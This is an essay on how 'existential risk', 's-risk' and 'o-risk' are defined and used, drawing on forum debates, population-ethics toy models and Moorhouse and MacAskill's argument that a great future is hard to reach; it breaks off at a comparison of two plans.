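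Baumann describes a view on which every s-risk is an existential risk. On this view, a cosmic future has value only if it contains no severe suffering, so any s-risk threatens humanity's potential by definition. Aird agrees that on a sufficiently suffering-focused ethics, anything short of almost eradicating suffering might count as an existential catastrophe.

Some s-risks may also fall outside existential risk because the suffering doesn't last. In the case of the sadist, which Greaves calls "Short-lived astronomical suffering", the tortured people outnumber everyone we would expect to live after 2200, but they have no descendants, and their suffering ends with them. None of the s-risk definitions above requires suffering to continue indefinitely, so this is clearly a suffering catastrophe. It is also an existential catastrophe if losing a large fraction of the future's expected value is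 enough, but not if the loss has to be permanent. Greaves suggests that we might exclude the case by requiring permanence, because the disasters that worry people in practice are not brief ones like this.

"Permanent" is ambiguous here. The loss is permanent when measured from the 2020s, since it will always be true that the sadist destroyed a large fraction of the value the future was then expected to have. To exclude the case, the condition must mean that a large fraction of the remaining future's expected value is missing, whichever later date we measure from. The case then fails the condition, because someone living in 2300 would have as much to look forward to as if the sadist had never existed.

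The case also fits poorly into Sotala and Gloor's categories. They describe a pan-generational net suffering outcome as one in which things never get better, but their test counts happy and unhappy lives across all time. If the sadist creates enough victims, unhappy lives will outnumber happy ones even though things do get better. An s-risk can therefore be a brief period of terrible suffering in an otherwise very good history. O-risk differs because Robins defined it by how the long-term future turns out as a whole.

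### Two futures worth 40

We can test Guthmann's suggestion by comparing two futures on a view that weighs happiness and suffering equally. We assume the best feasible future contains 100 units of happiness and no suffering.

In the *quiet future*, humanity stays small. Everyone is happy, nobody suffers, and happiness over the whole of history totals 40 units. In the *divided future*, humanity spreads across the galaxy and produces 90 units of happiness, but also 50 units of suffering, perhaps among the minds that do its work. Both futures have a net value of 40, which is well above extinction and far below the best possible future, so both seem to match Robins's description of a future that is okay but much worse than it could have been.

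Only the divided future can be an s-risk. The quiet future contains no suffering, so it can't exceed the threshold for an s-risk, however low we set it. If a small s-risk is something like factory farming, which Baumann calls structurally similar to an s-risk but smaller in scale, then the quiet future isn't a small s-risk either. It lacks 60 units of happiness, but nobody in it needs to be rescued.

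The label "smaller s-risk" would fit poorly even if the quiet future contained a little suffering. Suppose it had 41 units of happiness and 1 of suffering, so that it was still worth 40. Removing the suffering would raise its value only to 41, and the other 59 units would still be missing. The label would therefore draw attention to only a sixtieth of the shortfall.

The divided future shows that an o-risk is not necessarily a smaller s-risk. If 100 units is the happiness of a flourishing galaxy, 50 units of suffering is vastly more than has ever existed on Earth. On Sotala and Gloor's definition, this future is an s-risk if the suffering is severe, yet a person who weighs happiness and suffering equally should still prefer it to extinction. An o-risk can involve no suffering, a little, or an astronomical amount, because how far a future falls short of the best one is a different quantity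 from how much suffering it contains.

The strict forum usage separates s-risks from o-risks even further. If an s-risk must make the future worse than nothing, it cannot lead to a future worth having.

### When the comparison works

Guthmann's remark is more reasonable than this makes it sound, partly because Robins's post described s-risks as things that could cause widespread future suffering and did not say that the suffering had to be astronomical or severe. Many acceptable futures would fit that description. Suppose humanity settled most of the galaxy and each inhabited world had about as much suffering as Earth has today, alongside at least as much happiness. Many people would consider that future acceptable, perhaps even good. Its total suffering would still be astronomical, so it could be the outcome of either an o-risk or an s-risk.

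The comparison also works when suffering is what keeps a future from being great. Suffering accounts for 50 of the 60 units of value missing from the divided future, so removing all of it and changing nothing else would raise the future's value from 40 to 90, which is enough to make it near-best. Improving that future would involve much the same work as preventing s-risks, such as making sure people recognise which minds can suffer. If Guthmann was picturing acceptable futures in which something like factory farming continues, it was fair to call them smaller s-risks.

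We can't tell from a one-line reply which kind of future Guthmann had in mind. Robins's definition covers both, so the quiet future is a counterexample if the suggestion is about all o-risks. This conclusion assumes that 60 units of unrealised happiness are a loss.

### If suffering counts for more

The two futures come out equal only because we have given happiness and suffering equal weight. More generally, if H is the amount of happiness, S the amount of suffering and w the weight we give to suffering, then

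value = H − w × S.

When w is 1, we get the symmetrical view of classical utilitarianism, the theory that the best outcome is the one with the greatest balance of happiness over suffering. On that view, as Sotala and Gloor put it, 10²⁰ happy lives may be as good as 10²⁰ miserable lives are bad. A classical utilitarian could accept an astronomical amount of suffering in return for even more happiness, and so would consider the divided future disappointing but not disastrous.

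When w is 2, the quiet future is still worth 40, but the divided future is worth 90 − 100 = −10. The divided future is worse than extinction whenever w is above the break-even weight of 90/50 = 1.8. So people who give suffering only about twice the weight of happiness, which is hardly an extreme position, would no longer call the divided future okay. For them it is much worse than an o-risk, and the quiet future, where no one suffers, is the clearer example of what Robins described.

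This exchange rate also affects priorities. Baumann's FAQ reports Althaus's suggestion to compare how much happiness is needed to make up for a unit of suffering with how much suffering we expect in the future per unit of happiness. If the product of these two ratios is more than 1, the expected suffering outweighs the expected happiness. Someone who expects a tenth as much suffering as happiness and gives suffering five times the weight gets 0.5, and should think the future is worth having on balance. At twenty times the weight, the product is 2, and the future is worse than nothing on average. Two people with identical forecasts can therefore disagree about whether survival is good on balance, even before they consider how close a surviving civilisation might come to the best possible future.

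A number for w doesn't capture every reason for giving priority to suffering. Sotala and Gloor describe several reasons, which lead to different conclusions about what is wrong with the quiet future.

Prioritarians think a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, so they would see helping the sufferers in the divided future as urgent. They also have some reason to make happy people happier, so they could still think the quiet future falls short, though they would see that shortfall as less urgent.

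Another view holds that we should make people happy but have no comparable reason to create more happy people. On this view, it matters a great deal why the quiet future has only 40 units of happiness. If its inhabitants are much less happy than they could have been, they have missed out on something. But if they are as happy as anyone could be and there are just few of them, nobody has lost anything, because the people who might have existed do not exist to miss it. An empty galaxy would therefore be no tragedy. This idea appeals to many people, but Sotala and Gloor acknowledge that it is notoriously hard to turn into an acceptable theory. Some versions avoid the difficulty by saying that a new life is neutral if it contains no suffering or frustrated desires and bad otherwise, which is a lot to accept just to avoid regretting an empty galaxy.

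Some people think that no amount of happiness can make up for torture-level suffering. For them, the divided future's 90 units of happiness can't outweigh its 50 units of suffering if even a small part of that suffering is so extreme. They can still consider happiness good, and could agree with a classical utilitarian that the quiet future is far from ideal.

The last view has the most interesting consequences for Guthmann's suggestion. It holds that happiness is simply the absence of suffering, and Sotala and Gloor trace it to Epicureanism and to Buddhist and other traditions. On this view, when pleasure stops we crave it, and this craving is a form of suffering, as are boredom, thirst, itches and worry. Pleasure is good because it distracts us from suffering, so adding pleasure to a state of perfect tranquillity would not improve it, and creating happy people has no value in itself.

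If that is right, an acceptable future can fall short only by containing some suffering, perhaps because people in it are often restless or bored. Its problem would then be of the same kind as an s-risk, only milder, and Guthmann's description would fit every genuine case of o-risk. The quiet future, as we described it, contains no suffering, so on this view it doesn't fall short at all and isn't a counterexample.

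The scale also fails for anyone who gives happiness no independent value. Painless extinction prevents all future suffering, so no future in which humanity survives could score above 0, and a merely acceptable future could not fall between extinction and the best feasible one.

### Complaints about "existential risk"

People who prioritize preventing suffering object to the term "existential risk" because it puts human extinction in the same category as a permanent, hellish dystopia, as if the two were about equally important. For someone who sees little loss in happiness that never comes about, a dystopia full of suffering is a moral catastrophe, while extinction may be bad chiefly because of what it does to the people who die. On this view, the category is too broad to be much use in setting priorities.

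A forum post, *Existential risk is badly named*, makes a related objection about stagnation, in which humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity. It argues that the main reason to care about maturity is that it would let us create as many conscious beings as possible, a goal that makes sense only on moral theories most people don't hold. Many more people care about preventing extinction, if only because they don't want everyone to die. Grouping stagnation with extinction may therefore make the case for preventing extinction look weaker than it is. The post overstates the importance of population size, since an advanced civilisation could also cure diseases and give the same number of people much better lives. But it is right that people who don't mind the galaxy staying empty will not be alarmed by comfortable stagnation.

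People with more symmetrical views have complained in return that "s-risk" covers too much. It can refer to a hellish universe or, on the looser definitions, to one that would be a utopia by ordinary standards. Gloor and the Center on Long-Term Risk evidently took this complaint seriously enough to change their definition.

According to LessWrong's topic page, some existential risks are frightening because they cause bad experiences, not just because they prevent good ones. Most of the disagreement about Guthmann's reply concerns this difference. The quiet future prevents good experiences and causes no bad ones, so if it is a milder version of any established category, it is closer to an existential catastrophe than to an s-risk.

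## How are "x-risk" and "s-risk" used in practice?

Many people use "x-risk" to mean human extinction. They would be puzzled to hear the quiet future called a mild existential catastrophe, because humanity doesn't go extinct in it. Robins used the term this way, and so do journalists and many effective altruists, including some who have read the published definitions.

### "X-risk" as another word for extinction

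Research centres started out with a broad meaning of "existential risk". Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, partly to study existential risks, and its FAQ described an existential risk as one that "threatens the entire future of humanity". The institute added that it might be an existential catastrophe if machines or some new species replaced us and had far worse lives than ours.

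Still, extinction has always been the standard example. Bostrom subtitled his 2002 paper *Analyzing Human Extinction Scenarios and Related Hazards*, and people who begin with the broad definition often slip into the narrow one. One online reference entry for AI safety researchers gives permanent global totalitarianism as an example of an existential risk, then argues that the probability of a past existential catastrophe must be zero because we exist. That is true of extinction, but not of a permanent dictatorship, which would leave many people alive.

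The difference matters more when someone puts a number on the risk. In *The Precipice*, Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century at one in six, which covers unrecoverable collapse and dystopia as well as extinction. Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, a chapter criticising the field, complain that the media repeatedly report this figure as the chance of extinction. Some effective altruists read it the same way. In *Discussion Thread*, the comments on a March 2025 forum debate, one voter cited Ord's one in six as a reason to think extinction risk was relatively high. If, for illustration, a third of Ord's total came from disasters that people survive, the chance of extinction would be one in nine.

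A smaller forum poll asked users whether they agreed with its title, *Bioweapons are an existential risk*. Voters had to decide for themselves how likely a catastrophe must be to count as "a risk". One chose 1 in 30, to match Ord's estimate for pandemics, while another took the phrase to mean a risk we should be concerned about. The organiser replied that the wording for a proper debate would have been "more than 5% extinction risk this century". This would have specified the probability, but by replacing existential risk with extinction risk, it would have excluded a pandemic that permanently ended civilisation without killing everyone.

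Public statements and surveys usually mention extinction. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. Researchers later asked people at an event how strongly they agreed with it. After the event, they also asked how much the participants had already heard about arguments that advanced AI "could pose an existential risk to humanity".

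By the published definitions, both questions cover a future in which AI kills everyone, but only the question about existential risk covers one in which AI keeps humans as pets or helps a dictator rule forever. Participants who had never read Bostrom or Ord might well have thought the two questions meant the same thing.

Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a more recent poll, which concerned extinction alone. The magazine *The Argument* surveyed 3,008 registered voters in the United States between 29 May and 3 June 2026. It found that 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, though only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. The 27% figure does not measure how many voters expect AI to leave humanity alive but permanently worse off, since someone who thought this nearly certain could truthfully have said that extinction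 was unlikely.

### Should extinction have its own abbreviation?

One user of the Effective Altruism Forum thought people say "x-risk" when they mean extinction risk simply because they want a short term and extinction risk has no abbreviation. The user suggested e-risk, d-risk (for death or disappearance) and a-risk (for annihilation), but admitted that e-risk might cause confusion because "existential" also begins with an e.

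One reply illustrated the problem. Its author wanted "x-risk" to keep meaning extinction risk, and proposed "doom" as a broader word that would also cover s-risks and the permanent loss of humanity's potential. The author then added a correction, admitting to having fallen for the original confusion, because "x-risk" had always been short for existential risk, and now suggested "x-risk" for extinction and "ex-risk" for existential risk. The person who had started the discussion liked "doom" for the broad category, and pointed out that "extinction" at least has the sound of an x.

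Others doubted that extinction needed an abbreviation. One commenter thought abbreviations make a subject harder for newcomers to understand, and should be used only for long names that people use constantly. Another objected that existential risk already includes extinction, so a separate label would mostly be an attempt to make extinction seem more important. The proposer replied that a label can also help people give something less attention, if it makes clear what they are talking about.

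The commenter who worried about importance also seems to have misunderstood "extinction risk". They gave the example of climate change, which they considered less important than existential risks because it might wipe out many species but leave plenty of life on Earth. The proposer meant the extinction of humanity or intelligent life, not other species. So even writing "extinction risk" in full would not have prevented every misunderstanding.

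### Existential Choices Debate Week

The most detailed evidence of how people use these terms comes from a debate that the forum held from 17 to 23 March 2025. Users placed their avatars on a scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement with the statement that extra effort would do more good "reducing the chance of our extinction" than "increasing the value of futures where we survive". Voters had to think about where the next talented person or funder would achieve the most.

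In *Announcing: Existential Choices Debate Week*, Toby Tremlett, who organised the week, called extinction "far narrower" than existential risk, which also includes irreversibly bad futures, such as one under an immortal dictator or one trapped in pre-industrial scarcity. Work to prevent these futures counted as increasing the value of the future, as did work to prevent s-risks and any attempt to turn an acceptable future into an excellent one. Someone who had spent their career on existential risk in Ord's sense could therefore have done work that mostly counted against the statement.

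Tremlett defined "our" extinction as the extinction of intelligent life that originated on Earth, not just of humans, because he thought most of the value we can expect lies in futures where digital minds matter morally and are flourishing. He acknowledged the odd consequence that if AI systems killed every human but were conscious and went on to live good lives, this would not count as extinction, and he decided to treat that as "a feature not a bug".

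Many voters found this hard to accept. In a comment gathered in *Discussion Thread* (Tremlett, 2025), William Kiely objected that the footnote defining "our" completely changed the meaning of the statement. Under that definition, an AI could wipe out humanity this century without causing extinction, as long as the AI continued to exist. Kiely ignored the footnote and voted "fairly strongly agree".

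Owen Cotton-Barratt kept closer to the definition and voted the other way. He thought AI x-risk deserved the most attention, but that nearly all work on it would improve futures in which "we" survive, even if all humans die. Another user, Robi Rahman, assumed that Cotton-Barratt had misread the scale, and Tremlett had to explain that the vote was correct. Someone who saw only the avatars might have concluded that Cotton-Barratt cared less about AI risk than people who voted "agree".

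One commenter on the announcement thought that reducing the risk of an AI takeover was a good use of people's time, but that a takeover would kill nearly all humans only about a third of the time. Their vote therefore depended entirely on whether the other two thirds counted as extinction under this definition. Tremlett advised people in this position to consider why they valued the work, saying they should agree if preventing a takeover was valuable mostly because it avoided extinction, and disagree if it was valuable because it gave humans more democratic control of the future. Under this rule, two people doing the same job could rightly vote for opposite sides.

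MacAskill tried to clarify the debate by distinguishing human extinction, in which humans and their descendants die out, from total extinction, in which no intelligent life from Earth remains. The debate was about total extinction, so he pointed out that most AI safety work fell on the "value" side, which is very different from how people have traditionally presented it. He suggested discussing four aims instead: making sure there is any future for intelligent life from Earth, making human-controlled futures more likely, making them better, and making AI-controlled futures better. Cotton-Barratt proposed contrasting the first two with the last two, which would have put preventing an AI takeover back on the same side as preventing extinction.

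During the week, Tremlett considered changing the definition so that replacement by an AI with no consciousness or moral value would count as extinction, while replacement by morally valuable minds would not. Cotton-Barratt disliked building judgements about moral value into the question, because people might never agree on what counted as extinction. He also asked whether replacement by an AI civilisation would count as extinction if one small component of it had a little moral value.

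The table compares what three terms cover.

| Future | "Extinction" in everyday use | "Existential catastrophe" as Bostrom and Ord define it | "Extinction" in the debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills everyone, and the machines that remain are not conscious | Yes | Yes | Disputed |
| AI kills everyone, and conscious machines go on to live good lives | Yes | Not if they count as our successors | No |
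| A permanent dictatorship keeps humanity in misery | No | Yes | No |
| Everyone is comfortable, but the future is worth only 40 out of 100 | No | Depends on how large a loss has to be | No |

These differences also affected the probabilities that voters gave. One thought the chance of extinction this century, as the debate defined it, was far below 1%, and added that most "existential risk" work is not aimed directly at preventing it. Another thought the chance was above 50% within five years unless people did more to stop it. They probably disagreed about AI as well, but some of the gap could come from whether they would count machines that replaced us as survivors.

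Several people misunderstood which side existential risk was on. Hawk Yang contrasted increasing the value of the future, which seemed broad enough to include foreign aid, with "X-Risk stuff", which seemed niche. Maxime Riché replied that increasing the value of the future was a way to reduce x-risk, since a misaligned AI that survived a takeover would not count as extinction. Jelle Donders leaned towards disagreeing with the statement because existential risks are much broader than extinction, but would have leaned towards agreeing if it had said "existential" instead of "extinction" and "thrive" instead of "survive". Dylan Richardson changed his position after realising that he had misinterpreted the statement when he voted.

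Tremlett's closing post, *Best of: Existential Choices Week*, presented the final vote as an image rather than figures. Even an exact average would be hard to interpret, because Kiely and Cotton-Barratt were in effect answering different questions. Both were interested enough in the subject to vote and explain their votes. Members of the public, who get no footnotes, probably vary at least as much in what they take the terms to mean.

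Some users thought the main problem was the choice between the two aims, not the vocabulary. A user called jackva argued that few projects clearly serve only one aim, and that publicly debating trade-offs between extinction and other losses would make effective altruists seem out of touch. A commenter on the announcement drew a comparison with a serious car crash, which is worth avoiding both because it might kill you and because it could make your life much worse if you survived. If most projects help with both aims, using "x-risk" vaguely may do little harm when people are deciding what to work on. It does more harm when they estimate probabilities, or compare a disaster that kills everyone with one that doesn't.

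### When the terms include too much

People also use the terms more broadly than they were defined. In a discussion on the forum LessWrong that was supposed to be about existential risk as Ord defined it, one writer complained that someone was stretching the definition to include "anything suboptimal". The writer objected that this would cover everything that is, or ever could be, wrong in the world.

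The other person replied that they meant only what is suboptimal "in a way that causes suffering on an astronomical scale". Their examples were a dystopia that fills a galaxy, one that lasts for thousands of years, and one with an extremely large number of beings who matter morally, such as uploaded minds. This is close to the usual definition of an s-risk, although a miserable society that lasted a few thousand years on one planet might not contain vastly more suffering than Earth's whole history, especially if we count the suffering of animals in that history.

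Neither writer wanted "existential risk" to include a future that was simply disappointing. The first treated that idea as absurd, and the second denied having meant it. Their use of the term would exclude the quiet future, unless it was disappointing enough to meet Ord's definition.

People sometimes use "s-risk" loosely too. In the discussion about abbreviations, the proposer gave factory farming as an example of an s-risk that is not an existential risk. Another user replied that factory farming would have to become locked in across space before its scale was astronomical. The proposer was using the term much as Robins did, for suffering that is widespread but not astronomical.

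When people compare x-risks with s-risks, they often use "x-risk" in its narrow sense, even if they don't say so. One voter in the March 2025 debate preferred nonexistence to intense suffering, and concluded that we should prioritise reducing s-risks over x-risks. This contrast makes sense if x-risks are risks of extinction, but much less sense on the broad definition, because a permanent dystopia full of suffering is both an s-risk and an x-risk.

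People sometimes choose a term for strategic reasons. Alistair Stewart, another voter, supports a moratorium on the most advanced AI, much more to prevent intense suffering than to prevent extinction. But he thinks it is better to present the moratorium as a way of reducing x-risk, partly because this communicates the danger more effectively to the public. So how often people talk about x-risk is not a reliable guide to how many of them care most about extinction.

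### Cremer and Kemp's objection to the broad definition

Cremer and Kemp give a reason to study extinction separately, which lends some support to the narrow use of "x-risk" that has so far looked like a mistake. They object that the main definitions of existential risk all depend on the loss of future value or potential, so anyone who applies them must first decide which futures are valuable. In their view, the field has usually based this decision on three beliefs that most people do not share: that we should explore "posthuman" ways of living, that we should maximise total wellbeing in the universe, and that the far future should dominate many of our present choices.

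Cremer and Kemp's most striking example is a future in which humans live sustainably and equitably for a billion years without major technological progress. On Bostrom's definition this is an existential catastrophe, just as extinction in a nuclear war would be. They think many people would find it counterintuitive to treat the two as morally equivalent. Bostrom's classification implies only that humanity loses a very large part of what was possible in both cases, not that they are equally bad. But someone who sees little value in advanced technology has no reason to accept that the sustainable future loses so much.

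Ord's definition avoids the problem in theory, because he leaves open what humanity's potential is. He hopes we will first make ourselves safe and then work out what to aim for in a "Long Reflection", a patient discussion involving all of humanity. Cremer and Kemp reply that we can't identify threats to our potential until we have some idea of what it is. They add that we can't put off every moral choice until we are safe, because people with different values disagree about which path is dangerous. Someone who hopes to overcome the limits of human biology may see slower technological progress as a threat, while others see faster progress as one. Cremer and Kemp also think an abstract definition can hide moral assumptions, whereas Bostrom at least stated his openly.

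They therefore recommend separating the study of how likely extinction and global catastrophes are from the study of how bad extinction would be and what kinds of society are good. Researchers could then estimate the chance that a pandemic would kill everyone without first agreeing on the value of settling the galaxy.

This works best if "extinction" is free of moral judgements. Tremlett's difficulties show that it isn't when we ask whether conscious machines would count as survivors. Cremer and Kemp largely avoid this problem by focusing on *Homo sapiens*, whose survival we can check without deciding which minds matter. But a gradual and welcome change into another species would then also count as extinction.

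One reply draws on Greaves's point about permanent dictatorship. Whatever they think of posthuman life, even people who would not much regret extinction have a use for a concept that covers permanent dictatorship. Her definition also leaves open what is valuable.

Her reply shows that extinction alone is too narrow a subject, but it doesn't make the broad concept neutral, because two people who apply the same definition with different values will produce different lists of existential risks. Cremer and Kemp suggest starting modestly, by specifying dystopias that most moral views would reject. A permanent dictatorship that keeps nearly everyone in misery would surely qualify. The quiet future would not, because many people would see nothing wrong with a small civilisation in which everyone is happy.

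## How far short of the best might a surviving civilisation fall?

If those people are right that a small, happy civilisation is already close to the best we could achieve, there is little need for a term for futures that fall short. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue in *No Easy Eutopia* that this view is probably wrong. They think a civilisation could avoid every obvious catastrophe, become enormously rich, give people most of what they want, and still miss most of the value it could have achieved.

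### How big is the target?

Moorhouse and MacAskill ask what fraction of the futures open to a surviving humanity would be mostly great, meaning worth at least 50 out of 100. They give more weight to more likely futures and assume that nobody makes a serious, coordinated effort to bring about the best outcomes. They call a moral view "easygoing" if many of these futures would be mostly great by its standards, and "fussy" if very few would, say fewer than 1%. Crossing 50 adds no extra value, so raising the future's value from 10 to 20 does as much good as raising it from 45 to 55.

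Even if very few possible futures are among the best, people might reach one by aiming for it. Few ways of shaping metal produce a machine that flies, but aeroplanes are common because engineers set out to build them. The next essay in *Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) uses this analogy to introduce the separate question of whether future people would aim at what is best. *No Easy Eutopia* is about what happens if they mostly aim at other things.

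### Mistakes that prosperity wouldn't fix

Since the invention of farming, most people have lived in societies with some mixture of slavery, the subjugation of women, cruel punishments and rigid rank by birth. These arrangements came from moral beliefs rather than scarcity, and often even the victims did not see that they were wrong. Moorhouse and MacAskill think we are living through a moral catastrophe too. Tens of billions of farmed animals live in misery every year, which may cancel out most or all of the gains in human wellbeing. Opponents of abortion would instead point to more than 70 million abortions a year, over a hundred times the number of homicides, and socialists would point to extreme inequality. They all agree that the world has lost a large part of the value it could have had, though none of them has to think that extinction would be better.

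A great future could be easy to reach even though the present is flawed. Someone with chronic pain whose life is otherwise going well may need only a cure to have a nearly ideal life, and perhaps wealth and technology will fix the world's problems in the same way. So Moorhouse and MacAskill look for mistakes that could spoil even common-sense utopia, their imagined world of a hundred billion free and wonderfully happy people.

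A surviving civilisation might fall short of the best simply because its population is too small. Nobody in it would notice, because a larger population wouldn't make the existing people better off. It could also have the wrong balance between the number of people and how happy each one is. On the total view in population ethics, which adds up everyone's wellbeing, the ideal future might contain vast numbers of people who are each somewhat less happy. On a critical-level view, a life makes the world better only if its wellbeing exceeds some positive threshold, so the same vast population could make the world worse if its members fall below that threshold.

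A surviving civilisation might also mistreat digital minds, if there are any. It could treat them as property, and even if they didn't suffer, they might be much worse off than they could have been. But digital minds could soon outnumber humans, so giving them full voting rights could let them run everything, which would be a disaster if human values have some special importance.

People could also be wrong about what makes a life go well. At present this hardly matters, because health, money and education help people on almost any theory. But an advanced civilisation could design new kinds of beings whose lives would be good on some theories and not on others. It might fill the galaxy with "happiness machines" that feel constant bliss but have no friendships, knowledge or freedom. This could be close to ideal if pleasure is all that matters, but a nearly total waste if those other things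 matter in themselves.

Some mistakes concern resources. Whoever reaches other star systems first might keep them forever, or a civilisation might use up its resources early because it cares less about later generations. If it discounted the future by 2% a year, it would value a benefit five hundred years away at about one twenty-thousandth of the same benefit today.

These examples show how much reasonable people disagree about the ideal future, but not how likely each mistake is. Some of them are mistakes only on certain views, since someone who cares only about pleasure has no reason to regret the happiness machines. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that there is often no safe choice, because a future that would be excellent by one standard could be a catastrophe by another. They also suspect that great futures seem closer than they are because we tend to think life would be nearly perfect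 if we had some particular thing, but once we have it, we get used to it and want something else.

### Multiplying the factors

A single flaw does most damage if the things that make a future good multiply instead of adding up. Suppose the value of the future depends on ten factors, such as happiness, freedom, diversity and the treatment of digital minds, and that each reaches 80% of its best possible level. If we multiply them, the result is

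0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.107,

or about 11% of the maximum, even though the civilisation has done well on every count. To reach 50%, it would need about 93% on each factor, and to reach 90% it would need about 99%. Nine perfect factors and one at 10% would also produce only 10%.

Moorhouse and MacAskill use a probabilistic version in which each factor is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, independently of the others. Each factor averages 0.5, and the factors are multiplied, so each extra one halves the average value of the future. With five factors, the average is 1/32, or about 0.03. A future at the 75th percentile has a value of only 0.034, and one at the 99.9th percentile has a value of about 0.48.

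These figures are fractions of a perfect future, whereas the scale used here sets the best *feasible* future at 100. Moorhouse and MacAskill define the best feasible future as the 99.99th percentile, which is about 0.64 in this model. Dividing by 0.64 puts the average future at about 5 out of 100 and the median at about 1.5. The average is higher because a few excellent futures raise it.

Adding factors lowers the value of the best feasible future as well as the average one, so even a long list of factors need not bring the average score close to zero. With a hundred factors, the average product is around 10⁻³⁰ and the 99.99th percentile is only about ten times as large, so the average future still scores about 10. The median future, however, scores less than a trillionth of a point. In this model, the average score can therefore be 10 even when almost every future is nearly worthless compared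 with the best.

All these results depend on the factors multiplying, which is plausible for some of them. On total utilitarianism, for example, the value of the future is the number of beings multiplied by their average wellbeing, so a vast civilisation of the wrong kind of beings achieves very little. Moorhouse and MacAskill also compare the future to a person whose life is going well except for severe depression, which can spoil almost everything else. But some goods can make up for each other. If the ten factors were added instead, a civilisation at 80% on each would score 80 out of 100, and complete failure on one factor, with the other nine perfect, would lower the score by only 10 points. The truth could easily lie between the two, and Moorhouse and MacAskill call their model a toy model.

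The factors also have to be independent. If five factors always rose and fell together, the average value would be 1/6 instead of 1/32, and the chance of reaching at least half of the maximum would rise from less than 0.1% to about 13%. In the discussion of his launch post for the series, MacAskill pointed out that if value is a product, we have some reason to want a single decision-maker, since success or failure on the different factors would then tend to go together. He said he felt torn about this and leaned strongly towards liberal, decentralised societies.

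The model also assumes that no factor is negative. If factors could be negative, two negative ones would multiply to give a positive result, so a future in which people were both miserable and oppressed could count as good. A more sensible version would let only the average quality of life be negative and multiply it by the size of the population. A civilisation with a quality of −0.5 would then get worse as it grew, whereas the original model counts growth as progress.

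### Which moral views are fussy?

The size of the target also depends on how value grows with resources. An unbounded view puts no limit on how good a world could be. The unbounded views that Moorhouse and MacAskill take most seriously are roughly linear, so twice the resources, used equally well, produce about twice the value. Total utilitarianism is the standard example.

On a linear view, a mostly-great future has to use most of the resources we could ever reach. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so a perfect society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of the best feasible value. Common-sense utopia, which stays within our solar system, would achieve far less.

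If the best uses of those resources are much better than the rest, the future would also have to use them in almost exactly the best way. Moorhouse and MacAskill mention a preliminary survey in which over half the respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. That is weak evidence, since intensity isn't the same as value. Their main reason is that a future civilisation could use matter and energy in an enormous number of ways, so the best use, perhaps a brief experience of bliss on a computer the size of a sugar cube, would probably be far better than most alternatives.

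Uncertainty strengthens this argument. Suppose we think there is a 10% chance that the best use is 1,000 times as good as an ordinary one and a 90% chance that it is only twice as good. The expected ratio is 0.1 × 1,000 + 0.9 × 2, or about 102, even though we think a ratio of 2 is much more likely.

On a linear view, a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is vastly better than a guarantee of common-sense utopia. The gamble is worth about 0.0009 on our scale, while common-sense utopia is worth less than 0.000000005. Most people find this conclusion hard to accept, which is one reason to think that value has an upper bound and that, beyond some point, extra resources add less and less.

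A view that puts a bound on value isn't necessarily easygoing. If the bound applies to the value of the whole universe, most of that value probably lies in places we can't affect, perhaps in a great many alien civilisations. Our contribution would then change the total only slightly. Any smooth value function is almost linear over a small enough range, so in practice these views are linear too.

We could instead put the bound on the *difference* that humanity makes. If that bound is low, common-sense utopia might already be close to it, but the result depends on how we combine good and bad things. Let one unit be the amount of good in common-sense utopia, and let x units be worth x/(x + 1), which gets closer and closer to 1 as x grows. Common-sense utopia is then worth 1/2, just enough to be mostly great. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare a future with 10 units of good and 1 of bad to a future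 with 5 units of good and nothing bad. We can value the first future in two ways:

- If we subtract the bad from the good and then apply the formula, it has 9 units left and is worth 9/10 = 0.90. This is better than the second future, which is worth 5/6 ≈ 0.83.
- If we apply the formula to good and bad separately and then subtract, it is worth 10/11 − 1/2 ≈ 0.41, which is less than half as good as the second future.

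The separate method is extremely sensitive to bad things. Suppose a civilisation settles all 10²² star systems within reach and everything goes perfectly except in one, which is as bad as common-sense utopia is good. The good is worth almost 1, but that one system subtracts 1/2, so the future isn't mostly great.

Subtracting first avoids this, and it's the only approach Moorhouse and MacAskill consider that does seem easygoing, but they find it implausible for other reasons. A future with a million galaxies of horrors, exactly balanced by enough galaxies of happiness, would be worth nothing overall, yet adding one common-sense utopia around one star would make it mostly great. The view may also favour extinction, because if there is no limit to how bad a future can be, a tiny chance of a terrible one can outweigh a good chance of a near-best one. If there is a limit, any amount of further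 suffering would hardly count once the world was bad enough. And a view based only on the difference we make can favour one option even when another gives the universe at least as good a chance of reaching each possible level of value.

Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that easygoing views are probably wrong. But they reach this conclusion by elimination, and every theory they consider has serious defects. The gamble that linear views favour is at least as hard to accept as the balanced galaxies. Someone more confident in the goodness of common-sense utopia than in any of these theories could reasonably remain easygoing. The argument also covers only views on which we can compare any two prospects, which Moorhouse and MacAskill acknowledge is a very substantive assumption.

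### If we don't know which view is right

Most of us aren't certain of any of these theories. Moorhouse and MacAskill illustrate this uncertainty by dividing their confidence equally among three forms of utilitarianism. One is unbounded, and the other two share an upper bound on value, but only one of those two also has a lower bound. Common-sense utopia is worth 0.01 on the unbounded view and 80 on each of the others, for an average of about 53. It would then be about as good as a gamble with a 53% chance of the best feasible future and a 47% chance of extinction.

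This average treats the gap between extinction and the best feasible future as equally important on all three views, which Moorhouse and MacAskill think can't be right. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the part of the universe we could affect is over a billion times larger than they had thought. Under this method, anyone who learned of this should have given the unbounded view less than a billionth of its previous weight when judging a project of fixed size. It would be absurd for a theory on which scale matters so much to lose its influence because the universe turned out to be larger than expected.

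The method makes a great difference in practice. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare two plans:

| Plan | Near-best future | Common-sense utopia | Extinction | Dystopia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 5% | 90% | 5% | 0% |
| Ambitious | 70% | 0% | 20% | 10% |

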